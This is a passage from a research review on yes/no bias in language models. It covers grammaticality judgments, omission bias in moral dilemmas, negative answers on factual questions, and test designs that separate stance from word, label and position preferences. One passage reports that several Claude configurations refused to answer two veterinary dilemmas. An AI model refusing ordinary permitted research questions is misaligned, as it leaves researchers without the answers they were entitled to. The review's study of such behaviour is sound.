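The two methods still agreed poorly. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25. Both methods were usually right, so the low figure means they tended to fail on different pairs. A fixed preference for one label cannot explain the disagreement, because the reversed answers had already removed any such preference.

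Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers draw on its own probabilities. If they did, the answers should predict those probabilities better than the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as one trained on the same data in a different order. The answers showed no such advantage. A model's answers about grammar are informative, but they are a poor guide to the probabilities it uses when it writes.

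### Newer models and harder sentences

The models in the original dispute are obsolete, and the finding that asking gives near-chance results on textbook English no longer holds for current models. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) reports that base models appear unable to give explicit grammaticality judgments, even though their surprisal distinguishes acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. They seem to gain this ability after light fine-tuning on instruction data that contain no grammaticality judgments. Presumably the base model has already learned the grammar, and fine-tuning teaches it to answer questions.

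Rating scales avoid "yes" and "no". In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 typically rated grammatical sentences 4 or 5 and ungrammatical ones 1 or 2. In English, GPT-4 was right on every item for two of the three constructions and on 83% of items for the third. In Norwegian, it scored 29% on that third construction, a gap between languages that changing the response format does not remove.

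Models still get some sentence pairs wrong when forced to choose between them. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked to reason about which of two sentences was more acceptable, preferred "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes" to the correct "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes". Models often began by paraphrasing the sentences, and the paraphrases tended to lose the feature that determined which one was acceptable.

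The largest recent test, *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), is also the hardest. It covers 53 models, released between May 2024 and June 2026, and 30 languages, each with 50 sentences that contain errors and 50 that don't. Linguists wrote the sentences to mislead models and kept only those that fooled at least two of a panel of five models. The best model reached a Matthews correlation of 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That corresponds to about 68% accuracy if models accept bad sentences as often as they reject good ones. Because the sentences were chosen for fooling models, the score is weak evidence of how well models judge everyday grammar.

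Burkert and colleagues asked models whether a sentence had "any grammar or spelling issues", so answering "No" meant accepting the sentence. The models mostly missed errors, which means that they said "No" too often. A general bias towards "yes" would have made them flag correct sentences instead. In 2023 the models had also accepted too many sentences, but by saying "yes".

Models seem to lean towards accepting sentences, whether that means answering "Yes" or "No", but the selection of sentences could have produced some of this pattern. In most languages, the linguists found it harder to write correct sentences that models would flag than faulty ones that models would accept, so the faulty sentences in the final set may be better at fooling models. The models also differ from those of 2023. Burkert and colleagues did not also ask whether each sentence was correct, so a preference for the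 word "No" could also explain the missed errors.

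## Is the lean towards the word no or towards a negative judgment?

A model that answers "no" too often may favour the word, or it may judge things more negatively than it should. Researchers can separate these explanations by asking for the same judgment in two formats and checking whether the negative answers persist. Several teams have done this since 2025 with moral dilemmas, opinions, news headlines and factual questions, and their conclusions appear to conflict.

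### Doing nothing and saying no

Most moral dilemmas ask whether to act, so someone who would rather do nothing has to say "no". Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that language models favour both inaction and the word "no". They first gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. Thirteen dilemmas were moral, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

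In the moral dilemmas, the models recommended inaction more often than people did. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by doing nothing. But if "no" always means doing nothing, a preference for the word "no" would produce the same result.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example of how rewording a question can separate a preference for doing nothing from a lean towards the word no. Suppose someone is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. If they prefer to do nothing, they will say no when asked whether they would leave the call to help, and yes when asked whether they would stay on the call rather than help. A respondent who says no to both questions has chosen opposite actions because of the wording.

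These two questions still can't distinguish a preference for inaction from indifference to the roommate, so the situation has to change as well. Suppose the meeting hasn't started and you are already sitting with your roommate, so helping means staying where you are. The table shows how three imaginary respondents would answer all four questions.

| Situation and question | Wants to help | Prefers to do nothing | Always says no |
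|---|---|---|---|
| On the call: "Do you leave to help?" | Yes | No | No |
| On the call: "Do you stay on the call?" | No | Yes | No |
| With the roommate: "Do you go to the meeting?" | No | No | No |
| With the roommate: "Do you stay and help?" | Yes | Yes | No |

An evaluator can distinguish the three tendencies by counting how often each respondent helps, does nothing and says no. Each respondent scores 100% on a different count and 50% on the other two.

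In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas and found that most of the models leaned towards "no" as well as towards inaction. People did not lean towards "no". An earlier preprint by Cheung, Maier and Lieder names GPT-4o as the only model that did not lean towards "no". A third study, with 491 people, found the same two biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. According to 404 Media, switching between opposite wordings of these dilemmas made a difference of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

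The preference for inaction looks larger than the preference for the word "no". 404 Media reports that in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. Even if "no" had meant inaction in all these questions, a word preference of at most 33.7 points would probably not explain a gap of nearly 50 points.

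Answering no to both wordings could also reflect a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes. Huang later used dilemmas from the same study to try to separate this tendency from a bias towards the word "no".

Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In their fourth study, as Dolan describes it, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases, while the version without that training showed neither. Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, also showed neither. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a single model family, and an untuned model that answers erratically would show weaker biases of every kind. In contrast, Bhatt and Ivanova found that on factual questions their instruction-tuned models leaned less towards one answer than the base models did.

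### A benchmark that joins them again

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of omission bias, with 218 dilemmas in two versions each. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which is now suffering, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for an instruction, and the model must decide whether to have the friend proceed. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model must decide whether to stop the friend. Choosing to have the deer killed means answering yes in the first version and no in the second, and choosing to leave it alive means the reverse.

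Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias because the model chose inaction both times, even though the outcomes were opposite. The rate of such pairs ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma-3-12B among their eight main models. In a supplementary test, it was 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12% for Grok 4.3.

This measure can distinguish a preference for an outcome from a preference for inaction, but it can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". Both versions ask about acting, so doing nothing is always "no". They correspond to the first and third questions in the table above, which a respondent who prefers inaction and one who always says no answer identically. The instruction also always lists "yes" before "no", which adds a possible position effect. A question such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would help separate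 inaction from the word "no", because answering "yes" would mean doing nothing.

The rate of answering "no" to both versions also needs a baseline, because a model that answered at random would say "no" to both a quarter of the time and "yes" to both equally often. Subtracting the yes-to-both rate from the no-to-both rate gives the net lean towards "no", which is the earlier measure β with its sign reversed. Ten of the 13 models lean towards "no" or inaction, by between 6 and 54 points. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 lean the other way by about 3 points, and Gemini 2.0 Flash does so by 16.

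Two noes are not always a mistake, either, because someone who believes that people should not interfere in such cases could sincerely give both answers. The dilemmas are also unusually hard, since Lee and colleagues kept only those on which an LLM, prompted to reason as five kinds of moral philosopher, favoured opposite outcomes. The eight models averaged 30% on these dilemmas and about 12% on a sample of those left out.

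Asking the models to reason step by step before answering cut the average share of double noes from 30% to 14%. Double yeses rose from 6% to 14%, so the net lean disappeared, although about 28% of the pairs were still inconsistent. Other prompts made the models give a tentative yes or no first. Double noes rose to 40% when the models then had to make the best case for the opposite answer, and to 57% when they had to imagine the situation with the default reversed. With the reversed default, Llama-3.1-8B answered no to both versions of 96% of the dilemmas. Lee and colleagues suggest that an early answer leads the model to rationalise inaction, but a tendency to stick with a "no" it has already written would have the same effect.

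### Ratings, digits and letters

In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) tested whether models still give negative answers when "no" is not an answer option. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, profiles of survey respondents and asked the models to answer as those people would. One task used 210 value statements, such as the view that abortion should be a legal option. In the other, the models judged 213 news headlines as positive or negative.

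The table shows the average share of favourable answers, meaning those that support a statement or judge a headline positively. Lu and colleagues counted ratings above the midpoint of the scale as favourable and classified ratings exactly at the midpoint at random.

| Task | Format | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Value statements | Rating from 0 to 10 | 74.5% |
| Value statements | Yes = support, No = oppose | 60.7% |
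| Value statements | 1 = support, 0 = oppose | 65.7% |
| Value statements | 0 = support, 1 = oppose | 58.7% |
| Headlines | Rating from 1 to 6 | 39.9% |
| Headlines | K and L, each meaning "positive" half the time | 24.6% |
| Headlines | "Is this headline positive?" (Yes = positive) | 23.2% |
| Headlines | "Is this headline negative?" (No = positive) | 59.3% |

With digits, support averaged 62.2% over the two mappings. A preference for 1 or 0 cancels in this average, and so does a preference for the digit printed first, because the prompt listed 0 first both times. Support was still about 12 points lower than with ratings, and the yes/no format lowered it by only another 1.5 points.

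Lu and colleagues found the same result for headlines when models answered with the letters K and L, whose meanings they also swapped. Neither letter means "no", yet the share of positive answers was 15 points lower than with ratings. Having the models answer yes or no to "Is this headline positive?" lowered it by only another 1.4 points. Most of the drop in both tasks must therefore come from something other than the word "no".

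When the question was "Is this headline negative?", "no" meant positive, and the positive share jumped to 59.3%. This may reflect a strong preference for the word "no", but it may also reflect the change in the question. Many headlines are neither positive nor negative, and a careful reader would say no to both questions about them. With K and L, each headline had to go in one group or the other.

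A constant pull towards "no" should also have appeared in both yes/no conditions. Lu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the answers. Compared with the K/L format, the log-odds of a "no" answer rose by 2.47 when models were asked whether the headline was negative, but by only 0.17, indistinguishable from zero, when they were asked whether it was positive. The reported preference for "no", 1.32, is the average of these two numbers. It measures a preference for the word only if the change of question itself had equal and opposite effects on "no" in the two conditions. If models have a high threshold for calling a headline negative, that threshold could account for some or all of the 2.47.

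### Is the middle of a scale the right cut-off?

The gap between ratings and binary answers depends on treating the middle of the scale as the point where opposition becomes support. Suppose a respondent rates three proposals 8, 6 and 3 out of 10. With a cut-off at 5, two have support. But the respondent may reserve "I support this" for proposals rated 7 or higher, and would then support only one when asked a binary question. The respondent's views are the same in both formats, and neither set of answers is biased.

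The headline scale makes this problem worse because it runs from 1 to 6 and has no middle value. For a neutral headline, a model has to choose 3, which counts as negative, or 4, which counts as positive. If it habitually picks 4, its ratings will make it look more positive than it is.

Lu and colleagues found that ratings and binary answers were generally correlated across items, as a shifted cut-off would produce. Their fitted bias for value statements was −1.0 in log-odds, which means roughly that a statement rated at the midpoint would get support in about 27% of binary answers. The estimate shows that the two formats use different cut-offs, but we can't tell from it which format better reflects the model's stance.

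For the headlines, the models' ratings showed no significant overall bias compared with those of eight human annotators, while their K/L answers were more negative. This is weak evidence that the ratings are less biased. The estimated bias in the K/L answers was −0.89, with a 95% interval from −1.74 to −0.02, which nearly includes zero. The annotators also gave only ratings, so it is unknown how they would have sorted the same headlines into two groups.

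People do not necessarily become more negative when they have to choose between yes and no. Lu and colleagues cite a study of Honduran households in which respondents were 13% more likely to say yes in a binary format than on a continuous scale. Models shift in the opposite direction, so they are probably not just imitating human survey habits. However, the models were predicting how particular people would answer, and their own judgments might shift differently.

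### Comparing two binary formats

*A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) avoided the midpoint problem by comparing yes/no questions with multiple-choice questions. In the multiple-choice version, the model picks between two options that spell out the content, such as a statement and its negation. Choosing the negation expresses the same judgment as answering "no" without giving that word as the answer.

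For each format, Song and colleagues calculate Δ, the accuracy when the correct answer is no minus the accuracy when it is yes. This is Hasan and colleagues' measure of bias with the sign reversed, so a positive Δ means a lean towards negative answers. The negative bias score compares the two formats:

Negative bias score = ½ (Δ in yes/no format − Δ in multiple-choice format)

Because of the factor of ½, the score equals the increase in the share of negative answers when the format changes from multiple choice to yes/no, provided half the correct answers are yes. Suppose a model gets 70% of both the "yes" and the "no" cases right in multiple choice, then 50% of the "yes" cases and 90% of the "no" cases in yes/no format. Δ rises from 0 to 0.4, so the score is 0.2, which matches the rise in the share of negative answers from 50% to 70%.

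Song and colleagues also tested whether the lean depends on the model's knowledge. They first asked each model to work out the answers, with an option to say that it didn't know. For questions from yes/no datasets, the model had to choose the same answer across three orders of the options. They then divided the questions into those the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or could not answer. The scores below are averages over seven datasets, calculated from the published values of Δ.

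| Model | Score, correct answer known | Score, wrong belief | Score, answer unknown | Δ multiple choice, answer unknown | Δ yes/no, answer unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.04 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.21 | −0.16 | 0.27 |

In three of the four models, the yes/no format produced more negative answers, especially when the model didn't know the answer. Song and colleagues conclude that the bias comes more from the format than from the meaning of the answer, and that models use "no" as a shortcut when they lack the relevant knowledge. Mistral doesn't fit this explanation, since its average score is slightly negative in every group.

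The score can also be positive for a model that has almost no lean towards "no". When GPT-4o knew the answer, its Δ in the yes/no format was 0.002, which is almost perfectly balanced. Its positive score came from a lean towards affirmative options in multiple choice, where Δ was −0.10. When Qwen didn't know the answer, it chose the negative option too often even in multiple choice, so part of its negative lean had nothing to do with saying "no".

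Models may favour a letter or position, so multiple choice isn't a neutral standard. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgments. An imbalance in the options could also affect the negative bias score.

### When "no" means "I can't confirm that"

Supplying a passage with the relevant information reduced the average score for unknown answers from 0.21 to 0.07. Offering "Unanswerable" as a third choice reduced it to 0.04. With that choice, models replaced far more of their "no" answers than their "yes" answers. Among unknown cases whose correct answer was yes, GPT-4o changed 62% of its "no" answers and 34% of its "yes" answers to "Unanswerable". For Qwen, the figures were 94% and 30%.

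Many of the original noes may therefore have meant "not as far as I know", which differs from believing the claim is false and from favoring the word "no". A yes/no format records all three as "no". However, when given the extra choice, models also withdrew correct answers. Qwen gave up 60% of its correct noes on questions whose answers it knew.

Song and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning usually amplifies negative bias. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly answered yes when asked whether the author of *Elizabeth and After* had attended the University of Toronto. When it reasoned before answering, it correctly identified the author as Matt Cohen but found no widely available information about his attendance, and changed its answer to no.

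The published values of Δ are more mixed. For unknown answers, the average score rose from 0.21 to 0.28 with reasoning. In the yes/no format, GPT-4o and Mistral leaned further towards "no", with Δ rising from 0.27 to 0.42 and from 0.06 to 0.33. But Δ fell from 0.64 to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.83 to 0.79 for Qwen. Qwen's score still rose, from 0.28 to 0.41, because reasoning removed its negative lean in multiple choice. The higher score indicated more negative bias even though Qwen had become less negative in both formats.

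### Where the studies conflict

Lu and colleagues emphasise a negative lean that persists without the word "no", whereas Song and colleagues emphasise one that depends on the format. Much of the conflict comes from their choice of comparison. Lu and colleagues compared binary answers with ratings, whereas Song and colleagues would compare yes/no answers with digits or letters. On that second comparison, the yes/no format adds only about 1.5 points of negative answers in Lu and colleagues' data, excluding the reversed headline question.

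That is much smaller than the 21 points Song and colleagues found for unknown answers, but the tasks also differ. A model can judge a headline from its text, and it predicts a person's opinion of a value statement from a profile of that person. Neither task depends much on recalling an obscure fact. The closest equivalent in the factual study is a question whose answer the model already knows, asked with a supporting passage. The average negative bias score for such questions was only about 0.01, or 1 point. The two sets of results are therefore compatible if the yes/no format mainly adds "no" answers when the model lacks information.

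The large drop from ratings to binary answers is a separate finding. Song and colleagues did not collect ratings, so their data neither support nor contradict it. The drop may reflect a real negative lean in forced choices or just a stricter cut-off. To tell which, we would need people's binary answers on the same items.

Missing information may also explain why reasoning removed the net lean in the moral dilemmas but increased it for some models on factual questions. A dilemma includes the outcomes, so a model can find reasons to act by thinking them through. When a model reasons about a fact it doesn't know, it may only confirm that it has no evidence, and "no" is then the permitted answer closest to "I don't know".

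Replacing yes/no with letters or content options usually removes both the word "no" and the proposition that the model could accept or reject. Song and colleagues kept the original yes/no question and listed "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" below it, so the model still had a proposition to judge but could answer by choosing an option. This reduced the lean towards negative answers in most cases for every model except Mistral. Because the proposition stayed the same, this is better evidence that producing the word "no" matters, provided that a preference for option A did not cause the change.

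## How can a test separate judgment from word, label and order?

Replacing "no" with a letter removes one possible bias but may add another, since a model can also favour a particular letter or the first option. To separate these effects, evaluators ask the same question several times, changing one feature (word, label or order) at a time. They can then calculate each feature's effect by adding and subtracting the appropriate answers.

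### A question and its opposite

The simplest design uses two forms of a question that pose the same decision and differ in one response factor, which Huang calls a flip pair. For example, an evaluator might ask "Do you approve of this plan?" and then "Do you oppose this plan?" Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the plan when "yes" means endorsement, and p₋ the probability that it endorses the plan when "no" does.

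Without a preference for either word, p₊ and p₋ would be equal. A pull towards "yes" raises p₊ and lowers p₋. Write z for the stance and b for the pull, both on a scale from −1 to +1. If the two effects simply add, then

p₊ = ½(1 + z + b)

p₋ = ½(1 + z − b)

Adding these lines removes b, and subtracting one from the other removes z:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

A model that endorses the plan 70% of the time under both wordings has z = +0.4 and b = 0. A model that always answers no has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, so z = 0 and b = −1. Its answers contain no information about the plan, so z = 0 doesn't mean that the model is undecided about it.

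An evaluator records how often the model says yes to each question. Adding the two yes rates and subtracting 1 gives b, the measure β used earlier to recount Braun's data. The difference between the rates is z, because the probability of a yes to "Do you oppose?" is 1 − p₋ and p₊ − (1 − p₋) equals z. An evaluator who called this difference "bias" would find a large bias in any model with firm opinions and none in a model that always says no.

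The same bias can look larger or smaller depending on the units. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* defines bias as half the difference, so a b of −0.4 would appear there as −0.2. Dong and colleagues, who trace the method to a 1946 paper by Cronbach, apply it to decision thresholds. Suppose a model's threshold for using a tool is +3 on their evidence scale when the model is asked whether using it would be wise, and −3 when asked whether using it would be a mistake, with higher numbers meaning more reluctance. The average, 0, is the threshold without the word preference, and the preference for "No" shifts it by 3 in either direction. If both thresholds were +2, the model would be reluctant to use the tool whichever word it had to answer with.

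### Both wordings in both orders

A flip pair gives the right stance but doesn't identify the cause of the pull. If the instruction always reads "Answer yes or no", "yes" always comes first, so b combines a preference for the word with a preference for its position. The evaluator therefore also asks both questions with "Answer no or yes".

Take an invented model with a stance of +0.2, a word pull of −0.3 (towards "no") and a position pull of −0.1 (towards the last option). It would endorse the plan with these probabilities:

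| | "Yes" listed first | "No" listed first |
|---|---|---|
| p₊ ("Do you approve?") | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| p₋ ("Do you oppose?") | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Stance, p₊ + p₋ − 1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Combined pull, p₊ − p₋ | −0.4 | −0.2 |

When "yes" comes first, the combined pull is the word pull plus the position pull. When "no" comes first, "yes" is in last place, so the combined pull is the word pull minus the position pull. Half the sum and half the difference therefore recover the two parts:

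word pull = ½[(−0.4) + (−0.2)] = −0.3

position pull = ½[(−0.4) − (−0.2)] = −0.1

An evaluator who asked only "Do you approve?", with "yes" first, would have measured 40% approval and wrongly concluded that the model leaned against the plan, since its stance of +0.2 corresponds to 60% approval. Reversing the options without changing the wording would have raised the figure only to 45%, because the model would still have had to answer "yes" to approve. Asking only whether the model opposes the plan, with "yes" first, would have shown 20% opposition and made the model look like a strong supporter.

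The four probabilities also provide a check on whether the effects add. If they do, the stance should be the same in both columns, as it is here. A difference would mean that order has a more complicated effect than shifting every answer towards one position.

Any one pair of sentences can have its own quirks, so Huang used 12 pairs per dilemma, each differing only in the verb. Dong and colleagues used three reversed wordings.

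### Incomplete sets

The cancellation works only when every version of an item contributes equally. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested how often a model chose "unknown", presenting each question in three rotations so that every option occupied every position. The researchers dropped any item with a missing rotation, because the remaining rotations would be unbalanced and could create a position effect. Even a balanced average can hide a lot of instability in individual answers. Using a single rotation would have changed the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of items switched between "unknown" and a substantive answer when the options moved.

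Dropping incomplete sets can bias the results if the missing answers aren't random. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at maximum reasoning, Huang's strict parser rejected about a third of the yes/no replies, almost all because the model had added emphasis and a full stop to the word. The share it parsed ranged from 44% to 78% across versions of the question and was higher for dilemmas where the model had a stronger stance, so discarding the rest would over-represent those dilemmas. A more lenient parser recovered nearly all of the rejected answers, and Huang reports that his conclusions about the direction of the effects held with it.

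### The word "yes" or the act of affirming?

The answer word is still tied to the verdict after wording and order are reversed, so the word pull of −0.3 could come from a bias toward the word "no", a tendency to deny, or both.

Huang separates them with letters. A typical instruction is to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no. The evaluator independently varies whether the question says "approve" or "oppose", which letter means yes, and whether the yes option comes first, which makes eight versions. The table shows how often the invented model might choose the letter that means yes. The model has the same stance and position pull as before, a pull of +0.1 towards the letter A, and a verdict attachment of −0.1, a slight tendency to deny.

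| Instruction | "Do you approve?" | "Do you oppose?" |
|---|---|---|
| A for yes or B for no | 55% | 35% |
| B for no or A for yes | 65% | 45% |
| B for yes or A for no | 45% | 25% |
| A for no or B for yes | 55% | 35% |

Each effect comes from comparing two averages of four cells:

- Stance: the model affirms 55% of the time when asked if it approves and 35% when asked if it opposes, a difference of +0.2.
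- Label pull: it affirms 50% of the time when A means yes and 40% when B does, a difference of +0.1.
- Position pull: it affirms 40% of the time when the yes option comes first and 50% when it comes last, a difference of −0.1.

With everything balanced, the overall average measures verdict attachment. A model that prefers neither affirming nor denying would affirm half the time. This model affirms 45% of the time, so its verdict attachment is 2 × 0.45 − 1 = −0.1.

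If the model is equally inclined to deny when it answers in words, denial accounts for −0.1 of the earlier word pull and the word "no" accounts for the other −0.2. Neither design tests that assumption, so this split is only suggestive.

The two causes can also offset each other. If a model favoured affirming by 0.3 and the word "no" by the same amount, its yes/no answers would show no word pull. Huang found sizeable verdict attachment in some models whose word pull was close to zero, and argues that no balancing of surface features could have exposed it. That claim is slightly too strong, because a balanced yes/no test does detect a tendency to affirm unless something offsets it. So in these models, either a preference for the word "no" offset the tendency or the tendency was stronger when they answered in letters.

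An evaluator who wants only the stance may not need all eight versions, because asking about both approval and opposition already removes verdict attachment and word pull from z. Using all eight is useful for finding the cause of a bias, which matters when a developer wants to fix it or predict whether it will appear in another format.

The eight averages can also be used to calculate four interactions, which measure whether one effect depends on another, such as a preference for A that appears only when A comes first. In tests with many more factors, measuring every interaction may require too many prompts. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias, reversed the answer keys, the order of the agree/disagree labels, or both. Testing these reversals with every combination of the other factors, such as language, would have required 134,400 prompt combinations before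 counting the questions and models. The study sampled from these combinations, so it could estimate average effects but not every interaction.

### What the letter stands for

In Huang's design, the model answers with a letter that stands for "yes" or "no", so it doesn't have to write either word. But it still reads both words in the instruction and has a proposition to accept or reject. Verdict attachment could therefore include some attraction to the word "yes".

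*Same Judgment, Different Yes* attaches each letter to a complete proposition, for example "Z: I oppose what Elsa did. W: I support what Elsa did." The model chooses between two statements, neither of which is a denial. It may still favour the second statement or the one that repeats a term from the question. After "Do you support what Elsa did?", the word "support" might draw it towards W. The paper calls this named-term pull and measures it by also asking "Do you oppose what Elsa did?" Reversing the options alone wouldn't remove it, because the question would still name the same term. The design also can't distinguish echoing a word from agreeing with the question, since choosing "I support" does both.

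A test needs to swap the letters too. If W always means "I support", a preference for W looks like support even when the options appear in both orders. If the letters stay in place while the statements swap, a preference for a letter cancels out across the two versions, but it can't be distinguished from a preference for that letter's position. To separate preferences for statement, letter and position, the test has to vary all three independently.

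Swapping removes a constant preference for a label, but labels that already have a meaning cause a different problem. Huang also tried plus and minus signs and found they did not behave as arbitrary labels. A model might choose "+" to express approval regardless of how the instruction defines it. Its stance would then appear as a preference for the plus sign.

Averaging over the two mappings can also mislead. If a model always answers A, its answer means yes 100% of the time under one mapping and never under the other, so the average of 50% makes it look undecided. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) compared how often a small Qwen model's answers to two questions disagreed under each question order. He converted the labels back to their meanings before combining the results, but also kept the results for each mapping. For several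 pairs of questions, the conclusion changed with the mapping.

A test can also give every option the same label. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) put a dash before each option and had models write out the full answer. A sentence-similarity model then matched each answer to the closest option. They tested this on 1,000 four-option questions made of random words, where chance is 25%. With the usual letters and five worked examples, some models scored above 95%. In most runs the answer marked correct had the same position in the examples as in the test question, so a model could score well by copying the pattern. Dashes and full answers lowered every model's median score, in several cases to near chance, but some stayed around 50%. Tests with identical labels therefore still need to vary the order and the examples. The matching may also be less reliable for stance questions, whose options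 can differ by a single word.

### Verdict attachment and acquiescence

Survey researchers also use a flip pair to measure acquiescence, comparing how often people agree with an assertion with how often they disagree with its opposite. Krosnick's averages for the two are 0.52 and 0.42, so b = 0.52 − 0.42 = +0.10. This figure combines any preference for the word "agree" with a tendency to accept what someone proposes, so it is most comparable to the pull in a yes/no flip pair.

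Verdict attachment is narrower. When it is positive, the model tends to affirm even when the word, label and position change. This is close to the definition of acquiescence but involves no claim about motive. Huang notes that it isn't sycophancy towards a user's view either, because the prompts don't express one. When verdict attachment is negative, the model tends to reject whatever the question proposes.

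### When the arithmetic fails

All of these calculations assume that anyone who doesn't approve of an action opposes it. But a model might use "approve" only for good actions and "oppose" only for terrible ones. It would then answer "no" to both questions about a tolerable action, giving z = 0 and b = −1, exactly like a model that always answers "no". Similarly, people in surveys are more willing to say that something should not be forbidden than that it should be allowed.

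Using letters doesn't solve this problem, because the same model would choose whichever letter meant no, and its neutrality would look like an attachment to the negative verdict. But letters can help rule out neutrality as the cause of a pull toward the word "no". Huang found that the pull largely disappeared when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no" but the verbs stayed the same. If neutrality had caused the models to answer no, they should have kept choosing the label that meant no.

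An evaluator can also replace the verbs with two complementary actions, such as leaving a call and staying on it. This makes the questions better opposites but changes more of the wording. When Huang rewrote the questions this way for three model configurations, the largest verdict attachment in his study fell to a level indistinguishable from zero. A verdict attachment measured with one kind of question may therefore not hold for another.

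The letter test also assumes that the model follows instructions such as "A for no or B for yes". If a model with a stance of +0.6 reads A as yes in a quarter of the cases where A means no, its calculated stance falls to +0.45. The missing 0.15 appears as an interaction between question wording and label mapping. A large interaction of this kind may mean that the model is confusing the labels. Asking questions with obvious answers under both mappings would check this more directly.

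Finally, the effects may not add. With a stance of +0.9 and a pull of −0.3, the formula for p₋ gives 1.1, which is impossible for a probability. A model with a firm view has little room to show a bias, so a small b may reflect easy questions. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* therefore describes its two quantities as an operational decomposition, not as pure judgment and pure bias.

### Why more calls don't mean more certainty

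Huang made 1.35 million calls to models, but his main analysis covers only 18 dilemmas. Repeating a question shows more precisely how a model answers it, but not how the model would respond to a different dilemma, and the bias can vary a great deal between dilemmas.

Suppose an evaluator makes 1,000 calls for each of 18 dilemmas, half with each wording, and the wording's true pull has a standard deviation of 0.2 across dilemmas. If the evaluator treats all 18,000 calls as independent, the margin of error is about ±0.015 when answers are evenly split. Variation between dilemmas alone gives a margin of 1.96 × 0.2/√18, or about ±0.09, which is about six times as wide.

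Huang therefore used a bootstrap that resamples dilemmas. It draws 18 dilemmas at random, allowing repeats, takes all the answers to each, and recalculates the pull. After 20,000 draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Dong and colleagues likewise keep all questions that describe the same situation together, and *Same Judgment, Different Yes* resamples whole stories.

Even this can overstate the certainty when there are few items. In Huang's simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time on average. His 18 dilemmas are also not fully independent, because they come from 12 source scenarios, some of which appear in both an action and an omission version. Results close to zero deserve particular caution.

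The table shows which effects each design can remove from the estimate of the model's stance, assuming that the opposite wordings are true complements and that the effects add.

| Design | Versions per item | What it cancels | What it cannot cancel or separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes/no question | 1 | Nothing | Stance, word, affirmation and position are all mixed |
| One wording, both orders | 2 | Position pull | Word pull and verdict attachment remain in the stance |
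| Opposite wordings, one order | 2 | Word pull, position pull and verdict attachment | Cannot tell which of the three caused the bias |
| Opposite wordings, both orders | 4 | The same three pulls, with position measured separately | Cannot separate the word from affirmation |
| Opposite wordings, both label mappings, both orders | 8 | Label pull, position pull and verdict attachment, each measured separately | Cannot separate verdict attachment from neutrality towards both wordings |
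| Letters for full propositions, opposite wordings, both orders | 4 | Position pull and named-term pull | Cannot separate echoing from agreement; a letter preference remains if each letter keeps its meaning |
| Identical dashes, full-text answer, one order | 1 | Label pull | Position pull, copying from examples and matching errors remain |

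## What do these tests find in current models, and what do they miss?

In the July version of his study, *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, Huang (2026) found that some leading models favoured the word "no" or the option printed last. None had a noticeable verdict attachment, so their extra noes did not come from a tendency to reject. In November he published a larger version with newer models, several of which did have a verdict attachment, but towards affirming.

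### Ratings as a reference

The November version covers ten models in 23 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. Huang made 1.35 million calls between June and August 2026, each in a fresh conversation at temperature 1. He used 20 dilemmas and took the texts of 19 unchanged from Cheung and colleagues. Several Claude configurations refused to answer two veterinary dilemmas, so the main results come from the other 18.

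If a model answers no to nearly every question, its answers reveal little about its stance, so Huang also collected ratings. He asked how acceptable an action was, from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, then asked the same about the alternative and subtracted the second rating from the first. If a model rates the action 7 out of 10 and the alternative 4, its score is +0.3 on a scale from −1 to +1. Because the score compares two ratings, it doesn't matter whether the model treats 5 out of 10 as support, which was a problem in Lu and colleagues' study.

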